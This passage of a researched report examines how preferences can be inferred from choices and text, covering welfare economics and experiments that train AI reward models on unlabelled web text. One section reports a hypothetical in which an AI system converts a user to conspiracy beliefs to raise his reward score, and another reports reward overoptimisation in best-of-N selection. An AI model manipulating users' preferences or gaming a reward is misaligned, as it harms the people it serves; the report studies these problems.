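The student never picks the links when the full working or the bare answer is available, so both pages rank above the links. The student picks each of those two pages at least once when the other is available, so neither ranks above the other. The analyst can say that a tutor who replaced the links with the full working would help this student, but can't tell from these choices whether replacing the bare answer with the full working would also help.

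How often the student chooses each page makes no difference here. If the student copied the answer on 99 nights and read the working on one afternoon, the two would still be unranked. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the scores depend on these frequencies. If four fifths of the recorded choices between the two pages come from late nights, the bare answer wins 80% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. If four fifths come from Sunday afternoons, the full working leads by the same amount. The student is the same in both cases, so the gap reflects when the data were collected.

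When P* doesn't rank two options, choices involving money can still put useful limits on the difference in welfare between them. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norman, who has two football tickets and would sell them for $50 in one setting but not for less than $60 in another. Having the tickets improves his welfare by between $50 and $60, a range that may be narrow enough to settle a practical question. When reversals are large and frequent, though, P* ranks very little, and the analyst has reason to reconsider which choices belong in G.

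### Which choices an analyst may discard

Removing choices from G can add rankings but never eliminates one. If the analyst excludes Thursday night's choice, the full working ranks above the bare answer, but excluding Sunday's choice instead reverses that ranking. The analyst therefore needs a good reason for excluding either choice.

Asking the student which of the two choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict, because the student has to answer at some particular time. If the analyst asks on Sunday, the reply is one more judgment made well away from the deadline, so the analyst can't use it to show that such judgments deserve more weight than those made on the night. Bernheim and Rangel reject the appeal to choices between choices for this reason. A further choice about which reply to trust would have the same problem.

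Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences is circular, because the analyst is trying to find the true preferences by removing the mistakes. Bernheim avoids this circularity by looking at what the person understood. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box containing apples and a yellow box containing pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it. Her judgment about fruit, which she cares about for its own sake, is fine, but she misjudges the boxes, which are only a way of getting fruit.

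Bernheim and Taubinsky count a choice as a mistake only if it meets two conditions. The person must, in some other situation, prefer an option they passed up, and they must have misread the options or their consequences when they chose, despite having the information to get them right. They call this misreading characterization failure. Misreading isn't enough alone, because Norma may prefer pears to apples, in which case she took the right box for the wrong reason. Nor is a reversal, which may just mean that she weighs things differently in different settings.

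Bernheim accepts several kinds of evidence that someone misread a choice:

- **Tests of a relevant concept.** Ten dollars growing at 6% a day for 15 days comes to about $24. If Norman will pay less for that investment than for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days, and he fails a test on compound interest, the analyst can discard his choice about the investment and keep his choice about the promise.
- **Research on attention, memory or learning.** Eye-tracking might show that people don't look at the lower part of a list. Bernheim and Rangel rely on neuroscience to discard drug users' choices made in the presence of cues such as drug paraphernalia, because addictive substances make a system in the brain exaggerate how well those cues predict a reward.
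- **Factual questions about the decision itself.** The analyst can ask Norma what she thinks the boxes contain. What she says afterwards can help as well, if she says that she forgot about the pears. If she says only that she wishes she had taken the red box, she may have changed her mind.

This is a demanding standard, and some well-known work fails it. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes sales tax than when it is added at the till, and treated purchases made when shelf prices excluded the tax as mistaken. Bernheim objects that the shoppers knew about the tax when surveyed on their way out. They may have forgotten it at the shelf, but someone would have to show that. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi met the standard by using pairs of equivalent investments like Norman's to evaluate a course in financial education. The course improved people's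 understanding of compound interest and moved their valuations in the right direction on average, but it didn't make them better off overall, because they were responding to its motivational rhetoric rather than its substance.

Acting on impulse is not enough by itself to meet the standard for discarding a choice. Bernheim and Taubinsky discuss Norma, who plans in the morning to have salad and orders pizza at lunchtime. Her choices fit the view of many economists that the pizza is a lapse, but they equally fit the view that people enjoy life by living in the moment and think too much when they plan ahead. If the student on Thursday night mistakenly believes that copying the answer is adequate preparation for the exam, the analyst has grounds to discard that choice. If the student knows that it isn't and copies anyway, the choice stays in G and the two pages stay unranked. This report's definitions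 call Sunday's choice considered and Thursday's an impulse, which gives extra weight to reflection. That seems reasonable, but it is a value judgment that the choices alone don't support.

### Other ways to recover what people prefer

Kőszegi and Rabin go further than Bernheim by trying to measure the mistake. Their main case is a gambler betting on a fair coin. Suppose, using invented prices, that after three heads in a row Norman will pay at most $4 for a ticket that pays $10 on heads, and at most $6 for one that pays $10 on tails. If he is neutral about risk and cares only about the money, he must think heads has a 40% chance. The true chance is 50%, and if he believed that, he would value either ticket at $5. The analyst can therefore infer both his error and his preference from his bets.

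This works because everyone knows the odds of a fair coin and Norman presumably doesn't care whether it lands heads, apart from the money. Few real decisions meet both conditions. Bernheim contrasts the coin with a security that pays Norma $100 if she passes a physics test. Nobody knows her true chance of passing, and she may want the money more if she fails. But if she offers $60 while mistakenly recalling that she passed 70% of her past science tests, and $80 once someone reminds her that she passed 90%, the analyst can discard the $60 offer without knowing her true chance of passing.

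Rubinstein and Salant also start from a menu and a condition, which they call a frame. In one version they compare options only through choices from pairs, whereas P* also depends on choices from larger menus. In other work they assume the person has one underlying ranking, which some mental process distorts differently in each frame. The analyst specifies the process, takes all the rankings the person displays (a behavioural data set), and asks which underlying ranking could have produced them. For instance, if voters tend to pick names near the top of a ballot, a candidate who wins from the bottom probably has real support.

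The difficulty is choosing the process. Bernheim describes a model in which people consider only options that pass a threshold on one measure, then take the one that scores highest on another. Norman thinks the threshold is for how good an option is and the second measure is how noticeable it is. Norma thinks it's the other way round. Their daughter thinks people care about both. All three predict the same choices but disagree about which choices make people better off.

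*How Are Preferences Revealed* combines several imperfect methods. Besides estimating models of this kind, an analyst can look at what people choose when they have to decide actively and can't just accept a default, what they choose after long experience, and what many people choose in aggregate. The analyst can also ask people what they prefer, or study the preferences of well-informed people. Agreement among these methods would be fairly good evidence, since each has different weaknesses. For example, experienced people may have different tastes from beginners, and averaging removes random errors but not shared ones.

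### The inner rational agent

All of these methods correct people's choices to find out what they want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that much of this work rests on an implausible picture of the mind. In that picture, each person has an inner agent that is perfectly rational and has consistent preferences, but a faulty psychological shell gets in its way. On this view, purifying someone's preferences means working out what the inner agent wanted.

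One of their examples is an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high, or whether there is a correct figure.

They support this with a thought experiment. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not determine which he should choose. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is in front, he makes no reasoning error by taking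 it. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had secretly held it all along.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preferences is among those Infante and colleagues criticise, questioned whether purified preferences lack a psychological basis and whether evidence about them is as scarce as the critics suggest. He also distinguished his own position from that of the behavioural economists. Infante and colleagues replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). Beck (2023) offers a different defence in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, arguing that purification requires only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. Nobody therefore has to posit a hidden reasoner. This seems to answer the complaint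 about psychology, but it is less clear that it helps with Joe, because he would be coherent whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is less exposed to this criticism than the others because it doesn't require the remaining choices to agree, although Infante and colleagues describe it as similar to purification. Bernheim suspects that people have no overall ranking until a decision forces them to construct one, and that "true preferences" are a fiction. If SuperReasoner's choices vary with the counter and he has misunderstood nothing, P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, which is what Infante and colleagues think an honest analyst should conclude. The drawback is that the analyst often has no advice to give.

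Cass Sunstein argues in *Behavioral welfare economics* that deference to informed choices should be a working presumption that evidence about welfare can rebut. People sometimes choose ends that lead to serious illness or an early death and get too little in return, even when no identifiable bias explains the choice.

### Tastes that change over time

The student's wishes on Sunday and Thursday differ, but one can imagine the same person wanting both. Over longer periods, people may come to want entirely different things, and their own earlier choices may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this for AI systems that can affect what their users want. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob wants never to see them, and the first exposure scores −100 by his own standards.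 It also turns him into a believer, and by his new standards each later exposure scores +100. A system that maximizes Bob's total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him if it has more than two steps.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But it would also hold a person to whatever they wanted at the start, including unhealthy patterns of thought they would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find flaws in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best action under them is to do nothing.

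Bernheim and Rangel's approach doesn't solve the problem either. If the analyst has Bob's choices from before and after his tastes changed, the two sets conflict and the approach gives no ranking. If the analyst has only the later choices, they agree perfectly, and the approach ranks conspiracy theories as unambiguously better for Bob. Agreement among choices is therefore weak evidence of welfare when whoever supplied the options could also have shaped the chooser's tastes.

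### Five questions to ask about a choice

Before treating a choice as evidence of what is good for someone, an analyst working in this tradition would need to answer five questions.

1. **Who chose?** It should be the person whose welfare is in question. Bernheim and Rangel allow substitutes when someone can't choose reliably, as with severe dementia, but the substitute has to resemble that person in the ways that matter.
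2. **From what menu?** A choice counts against an option only if the person could have taken it. Without knowing what else was available, an analyst can't tell a favourite from the only thing on offer.
3. **Under what condition?** The analyst needs the timing, the order of presentation and the default, and ideally some choices from the same menu under other conditions, since a reversal is invisible in data from a single setting.
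4. **With what understanding?** The person should have grasped what the options were and what would follow from them. Doubts on this point need evidence beyond the analyst's dislike of the result.
5. **For whose benefit?** Sen's committed helper chooses for somebody else's sake. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient does so too, and a shop assistant recommending a coat may have the customer in mind, or the commission.

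## Whether a piece of web text records a choice

Anyone who publishes a page has made choices, but the page usually shows only the result. The economists' five questions about a choice can help check how much of the evidence is missing.

### A forum reply and a product review

One example is a reply in a thread about Feynman's account of light, which Fan and colleagues print from their training text. A user asks whether Feynman means that light takes paths with many neighbours of nearly equal travel time. Fifty-five minutes later, another user answers that light simply takes the path of least time. For comparison, an invented reviewer writes, "I tested three blenders for a month, and this is the one I kept." The review is on a site that earns affiliate commission, a payment each time a reader follows a link and buys.

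| Question | Forum reply | Affiliate review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose? | The writer, under a username | The reviewer, or perhaps an editor |
| From what menu? | Unknown: a longer answer, a link and silence were all possible | Three blenders, if the account is true |
| Under what condition? | Date and clock time known, haste or fatigue unknown | Unknown: deadlines, free samples, commission rates |
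| With what understanding? | Partly known from an earlier comment | Unknown: the tests may not have happened |
| For whose benefit? | Unknown: the asker's, or the writer's standing on the site | Unknown: the reader's, or the publisher's |

In a comment seventy-two minutes before the reply, the same user had explained that the travel time is at a maximum or a minimum, so they probably knew that "least time" was too simple. They may have judged that a simpler statement would help someone who was still confused, or they may have been tired of the exchange. The reply would be a considered choice in the first case and an impulse in the second, but its wording would be the same in both.

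The review looks more like economic evidence, because it describes a choice from a stated set of options after long experience. But the description is reliable only if the reviewer is honest. The only certain choice is that the reviewer published the sentence, which someone who had never opened the boxes could also have done.

In both cases the writer makes the choice, but the welfare in question is mostly the reader's. Some datasets do better because they record readers' reactions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses Reddit votes to infer which of two human-written stories people preferred, although a vote total doesn't show whether the voters had read both. The physics thread, as printed, has no vote counts.

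### Rejected texts that nobody turned down

Continuation training compares a writer's text with alternatives the writer never saw. If the physics thread shared a batch with the page about the height of a room, one preference pair would mark the discussion of light as chosen and the ten problems about boxes as rejected, though nobody on the physics forum considered posting those problems. Fan and colleagues accurately describe such rejected texts as "plausible in isolation", since they are in the wrong place but may be perfectly good.

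When the chosen and rejected texts come from the same page, the same author wrote both, and the only decision we know the author made was to publish them.

Human ratings contain errors too, but each rater saw both responses, and random errors cancel out over many ratings. If each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will pick it about 98% of the time. Collecting more continuation pairs gives a more exact estimate of which text belongs with which prompt, but it doesn't bring that estimate closer to anyone's preference between the two texts, because nobody expressed one. Human raters can share biases that averaging doesn't remove, but even a biased rater has made a comparison that an analyst can try to correct.

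Automatically edited copies come somewhat closer to the options a writer actually had. The writer of a caption about a red fence could have typed "blue" instead. But some of Li and colleagues' other caption edits, such as shuffling the clauses or replacing the ending with part of another caption, produce texts that no writer would have considered.

The likelihood reward is based on a different set of options, because its derivation counts every text the writer didn't produce as one they passed over. This is true in the sense that anyone can type anything, but it leaves out what the writer knew. A marketer with no medical training who writes sales copy hasn't turned down the clinician's advice if that advice never occurred to them.

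*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a supermarket example of this error. A shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase is not evidence of a preference between the two packets, because the shopper didn't notice the cheaper one.

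Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure how much worse a robot performs when it assumes the wrong set of options. A simulated person showed the robot their best available route across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred the person's goals while assuming a different set of possible routes. Its performance was compared with that of a robot given the true set. The median loss was zero for every class of error, and some classes did no harm on average. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the best route was in the robot's assumed set but unavailable to the person, and the person also had routes missing from the robot's set. It was 0.23 when the assumed set contained all of the person's routes plus some extra ones. In the worst cases, the person's least bad route was the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava.

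Continuation pairs have both features of that worst class. Suppose a supplement seller chooses mild sales copy over an aggressive version. The aggressive version never appears in the data, but the mild one may be paired with a clinician's paragraph from another page in the batch, which ranks sales copy above medical advice. This probably does less harm than the lava example suggests, because the clinician's paragraph usually answers a different question and the reward model mostly learns which continuation fits the preceding text. The harm should be greater when the two texts cover the same subject.

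Economists have studied choice data with missing menus. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) deals with cases where the people who face a menu aren't a random sample. If a company sends free blenders only to reviewers who already like the brand, we can learn little about reviewers in general from a 90% approval rate. Its method puts limits on what the whole population would choose, but it requires data on how often each menu occurred. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) doesn't require that data. The analyst must still list the menus that people might have faced and the decision rules they might have followed, and it's hard to see how anyone would list the possible menus for a web page.

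### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose that an analyst did know every menu and could predict what a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this still wouldn't reveal what the person wants. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, haste and bias. The analyst sees only the resulting behaviour π:

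p(R) = π

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner that turns a person's reward function into behaviour could be one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. A person with such a planner would act the same way no matter what they wanted.

A more troubling case comes from reversing both parts. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

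(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A strong chess player who is trying to win makes the same moves as a player who is trying to lose but always picks the worst move for losing.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the strong player and the perverse one are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that a person wants nothing and just follows the policy π, or that their only goal at each moment is to do whatever they do.

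A realistic account of a human being probably takes a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally and call it a conjecture. The program has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to have less effect for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. These qualifications don't make the method work, because the reversed pair remains. Without further assumptions, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its loss under some compatible goal is at least half of the worst possible loss.

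Web text has the same problem as the perverse chess player, but in a form that is harder to dismiss. "This is the one I kept" could come from a sincere reviewer after a month of tests, an excited one on the first morning, or a paid one who never opened the box. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 reviews praise a blender. Perhaps 900 reviewers liked it and everyone was honest. Or perhaps only 500 liked it, and the seller paid 400 of the others to praise it. A million more reviews would give a more precise estimate of the share that praise the blender, but wouldn't help tell these explanations apart.

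The likelihood reward avoids the problem by assuming a planner, the nearly rational expert in its derivation, but this assumption may be wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises later theoretical work, which found that the assumption leads to the right best actions only if people take the best action more often than any other. For text, the best answer to a question would have to be the most common one. The paper also cites a result that, in some settings, tiny errors in the model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

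Even a correct model of behaviour may not determine the exact reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one condition that settles it is that the analyst knows some way of acting whose average reward is zero in every situation. A web corpus doesn't meet this condition by itself, because it doesn't come with a style of writing that everyone agrees has zero average reward.

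### Adding assumptions about people

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. The most constructive response to their result is to build some of these assumptions into the model and test how much it can then infer about people's preferences.

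In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences from choices while accounting for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation by dividing the value of a reward by one plus its delay. With the delay in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same rewards are worth about 3.23 (100/31) and 3.44 (110/32), so the person plans to wait for the $110.

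In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated person walks through a neighbourhood to find lunch on three occasions and ends up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the person prefers donuts. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the route can be evidence of temptation. Someone who sets off for the café but turns aside when passing the donut shop seems to be giving in to temptation, while someone who takes a long detour around the donut shop seems to expect to be tempted. When 120 people rated explanations for such routes, they also gave the highest ratings to temptation and its avoidance.

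This success shows that the Armstrong–Mindermann result doesn't make the problem hopeless. A few plausible assumptions were enough to recover a preference that went against most of the person's choices. Some ambiguity remained, because the long detour could also mean that the person was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues knew where every restaurant was and saw every step of the route. A finished web page is more like a record that somebody ate a donut, since it shows the result but not the steps that led to it. Drafts, deletions and the hour of writing would help show those steps, but a plain-text corpus rarely includes them.

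*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts. It finds that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the people decide imperfectly. For example, a doctor who treats an infection whenever its probability exceeds 20% is acting as if a missed infection were four times as bad as a needless treatment. Some web advice contains a similar threshold, such as "see a doctor if this lasts more than two weeks". With medical data on what two weeks of symptoms usually mean, an analyst could estimate the trade-off behind it. The trade-off would still be the writer's, and might partly reflect a publisher's fear of complaints.

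Writers also change their minds as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer from someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the best option by assuming that it is whatever the viewer chose last, but no method is guaranteed to show how much better it is than the others. Under the stronger assumption that the viewer's own estimates converge on the truth and that the viewer picks better-looking options more often in a specific way, the observer can also recover the sizes of the preferences. Both results require watching one person over time. A web corpus mixes first attempts and settled views from millions of people, and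 a passage seldom shows which it is.

Schwarzer and colleagues make no assumptions about bias. They collect behaviour from tasks where the reward is already known and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. This works well even when the behaviour is very poor, provided that new behaviour comes from the same kind of people and situations. To apply this method to web text, researchers would need many passages by writers whose considered preferences they had established in some other way. That would bring back the labelling that training on unrated text is supposed to avoid.

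### What people write about their own choices

So far, this report has treated text as a record of behaviour. Text can also describe the conditions of a choice, what the person understood and what they would rather want, none of which a list of purchases could supply. A shop's records might show that a smoker buys a packet every day. The smoker's posts might say that they have tried to quit twice, that they only buy cigarettes at the station, where their friends smoke, and that they wish they didn't want them.

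Text also contains judgments from people who aren't facing the temptation, such as someone who advises a student about homework but has no deadline that night. People give reasons, which others can check and reject, and they argue about what they owe to those who had no say in a decision. Much of this is closer to considered preference than a click or a purchase is. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that people regularly infer each other's goals from words as well as actions, and likens this to inverse reinforcement learning.

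Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences provides a further argument for text. They found that changing only the story around an example, while keeping its mathematical structure, can reverse people's intuitions about whether an influence on someone was acceptable. So the numbers alone may not determine the right answer, and text contains stories, which choice data lack.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result formally covers speech too, because speaking is behaviour, and a perverse speaker would say the opposite of what they want. Ruling this out requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say when they have no reason to lie. That is a much weaker assumption than that people act in their own interest. It seems safe for the smoker but fails for the paid reviewer, so its usefulness depends on how much of the text people were paid to write.

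Sincere statements can also conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side, and a study in which the order of the questions affected the values people reported. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Both are clear statements of what Alice wants, but a transcript containing both doesn't show which has authority.

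### How training treats a regret

A reward model may not use the reflective statements in its training text as judgments. Suppose a post says "I bought the first blender the site recommended. It broke within a week, and I wish I had read the other reviews." A human reader would think less of the recommendation. In continuation training, the purchase could fall in the prompt and the regret in the response. Training would then raise the score of the regret as a continuation of the purchase, but it wouldn't directly lower the score of "buy the first one" as an answer to someone who asks which blender to get. The likelihood reward has the same limitation, because a language model trained on the post learns to predict both the purchase and the regret.

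A defender can answer that how often a view appears in text is often a good guide to what people endorse, because writing takes longer than clicking and most people would rather publish advice they can defend. Suppose that 80% of students copy homework answers, but 70% of replies to "should I just copy the answer?" are "no". If each view had one standard wording, the likelihood reward would give "no" a 70% chance of beating "yes". On a question like this, text would be a better guide than behaviour to what people endorse.

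This may well be true of many subjects where people ask for advice and unpaid strangers answer. But it depends heavily on the prompt. If the student types the problem about the room instead, the common continuation may be "16 feet", and the score will favour that answer. The student who most needs the advice about copying is unlikely to ask for it. Advice can also be too demanding, because an adviser who recommends an hour of exercise a day doesn't have to do it.

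Designers can build a training method that treats people's reactions as judgments. *WildReward* (2026) takes conversations between users and chatbots, extracts 186,000 instances where the user's reaction gives usable feedback, and trains a reward model to predict that feedback. It uses no preference pairs, but each instance records a user's reaction to a particular response. On standard benchmarks, its models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, match or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. The reactions may still be impulsive, and a pleased user may be wrong. But *WildReward* counts a complaint against the response that caused it, whereas continuation training on the same conversation would reward the complaint as a good continuation of that response.

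## Experiments that train reward models on unlabelled data

A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it could match considered preferences better or worse than the formulas suggest.

Researchers mostly test these reward models on a benchmark, a collection of prompts and responses in which someone has marked the best response to each prompt. The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of prompts where the marked response scores highest.

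Fan and colleagues use two versions of RewardBench, a popular text benchmark. The first version gives two responses per prompt, so random guessing scores 50%. It covers chat, refusals of offensive or dangerous requests, and reasoning about mathematics and code. RewardBench 2 is harder and covers mathematics, factual accuracy, following instructions, safety, and questions with several acceptable answers. Most of its prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores about 25%.

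### Reward models from mathematical web text

Fan and colleagues trained reward models from four language models. Each saw 11 million tokens of mathematical web text.

| Starting model | Already trained to follow instructions | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | 70.0 | 46.2 |
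| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 73.8 | 57.0 |

The detailed results are for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by up to 7.7 points overall and up to 16.1 on the mathematics part. It rose by up to 5.4 on safety and up to 7.4 on the remaining parts, which have little to do with the training text. A reward model starts with a scoring layer of random numbers, so its accuracy before training varies by chance. Five untrained copies averaged about 26%, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%, and that variation would not easily explain a gain of 7.7 points.

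The gains are somewhat overstated, because each is based on the highest accuracy reached during training. The web-trained models also score well below the best models trained on curated preferences. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 61.3 on RewardBench 2, which is higher than the web-trained model with 7 billion parameters.

The improvement on safety is harder to explain than the one on mathematics, since pages of mathematics presumably contain few refusals of dangerous requests. My best guess is that the base model had already learned some way to distinguish a sensible reply from a harmful one, and practice at matching responses to prompts may have made that distinction show up in the score. If so, the preference came from the much larger corpus used to train the base model, and the 11 million tokens only helped to expose it.

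Fan and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 32 responses per prompt. Skywork's models usually picked better responses, but the web-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters matched or beat at least one of them on competition mathematics and on ToxiGen. In this set-up, the language model only has to say whether a ToxiGen statement is hateful, and each statement has a known label, so the benchmark doesn't really test values.

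Without the penalty on large scores, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics problems rose for small N, then fell as N grew, and ended below the accuracy from picking responses at random. Some bad answers got very high scores, and a larger N made it more likely that the sampled responses included one. With the penalty, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

### Why the position of the cut mattered

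When Fan and colleagues packed whole sentences together and cut only between them, instead of after a fixed number of tokens, the peak gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. The corpus, base model and number of training tokens stayed the same.

They attribute this to the rejected texts. Packing whole sentences discards many passages, so most stretches in a batch come from unrelated pages, and the wrong continuations are easy to spot. The ordinary procedure keeps the stream of text intact, so many stretches in a batch come from the same page and are harder to tell apart.

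This is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. A cut in mid-sentence could help by itself, because it gives the reward model practice at joining the two halves of a sentence. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to keep the same stretches in every batch and move only the cut. Two other comparisons support the emphasis on rejected texts. The overall gain was only 1.0 point with batches of 8, compared with 7.7 with batches of 32. Replacing FineMath with a noisier mathematical corpus reduced the gain less, to 5.3.

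About nine tenths of the gain disappeared when Fan and colleagues cut the pages differently, although much the same people had written, read and paid for them. Most of the gain should have survived if the text contained human preferences that any sensible comparison could recover. The version that worked also often compared passages from the same page, where the author's competence and the publisher's business model cancel out of the ideal score. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from learning which text fits at a particular point in an argument. That skill is useful for judging responses and may be necessary for recognising what people would endorse, but it is a different skill.

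### What an untrained reward model could do

A more demanding test is to train a language model to raise the reward model's score and see whether its answers improve. Fan and colleagues trained language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters this way, using the web-trained Qwen reward model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics problem, scored them, and made the responses with above-average scores more likely. As a control, they repeated the training with the same reward model before its training on web text, when its scoring layer was still random.

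| Reward model | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 0.268 | 0.789 | 0.423 | 0.876 |
| Untrained Qwen | 0.399 | 0.812 | 0.428 | 0.879 |
| Web-trained Qwen | 0.420 | 0.823 | 0.437 | 0.886 |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | 0.439 | 0.819 | 0.465 | 0.884 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 0.419 | 0.833 | 0.447 | 0.882 |

MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K contains school problems. In the headline result, the web-trained reward model raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 0.268 to 0.420. An untrained reward model raised it to 0.399, which is 86% of the same improvement, so the web text accounts for at most the remaining 0.021. In the other three columns, the web-trained reward model was ahead of the untrained one by 0.007 to 0.011. Because it was ahead in all four comparisons, the effect is probably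 real, though small. Each figure is the best of five passes through the training problems.

The untrained reward model may improve mathematics performance because it still contains the Qwen language model, which turns each response into a long list of numbers. The random layer adds these up with random weights. If some of the numbers track whether a solution is complete, the total may happen to be higher for complete solutions. That would help here because responses were limited to 512 tokens, and a language model that learns to finish in time will get more answers marked correct. I'd want to see this explanation checked before believing it.

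The total could just as easily have been higher for incomplete solutions, because reversing the sign of every random weight gives an equally likely scoring layer with the opposite ranking. A single random layer is therefore weak evidence about untrained reward models in general, and the 0.399 may be due to chance. Repeating the control with several random layers would show how much of the gain came from the web text.

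### Human feedback that was there before

The two strongest reward models in the first table started from "Instruct" versions of Qwen, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Such training commonly uses example answers and ratings from people. These two models, and the reward model in the policy-training experiment, may therefore have already learned human preferences before Fan and colleagues trained them on web text. Fan and colleagues say the Qwen models also started with higher benchmark accuracy and gained very little from larger batches.

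The Llama models had no such training, so they are better evidence about unrated text. They improved, but only to 33.2 and 36.2 on a benchmark where random guessing scores about 25.

Web training may be more useful as preparation for human ratings. Fan and colleagues took three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and trained each on the same mixture of four preference datasets. These are their gains on RewardBench 2:

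| Version before the preference data | Overall | Mathematics | Safety | Other parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain base model | 6.5 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Web-trained reward model | 10.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 13.1 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.8 |

The web-trained version recovered more than half of instruction tuning's overall advantage and all of its advantage on safety. Its safety gain here was much larger than any from web text alone. Perhaps the mathematical text taught the model a general skill of relating responses to prompts, and the preference data then taught it which responses count as safe. If so, a reward model trained this way still gets most of its values from the raters.

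Two other reward models, GRAM and POLAR, also learn which responses are better from labelled data, after pretraining on data without such judgments. GRAM first learns what responses tend to look like by predicting them from prompts, using pairs of responses that nobody has ranked. POLAR, which Dou and colleagues described in 2025, first learns to give two responses a high score if they come from the same language model and a low score if they come from different ones. The text for this stage comes from language models instead of the web. POLAR then learns from human rankings which kind of response to aim for.

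### Captions with one detail changed

In their follow-up work on images, Li and colleagues trained a far smaller reward model. They froze Qwen3-VL, a language model that can process images, and trained only a scoring layer, which has 2,048 parameters in the smallest version. Most training pairs consisted of a caption and a copy with an error added. The largest version matched 72.4% of the labels in VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of responses about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

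The captions carried no preference labels, but Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose which of Qwen's internal layers to read. In one version, reading the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than reading the last layer. Qwen3-VL had also been instruction-tuned.

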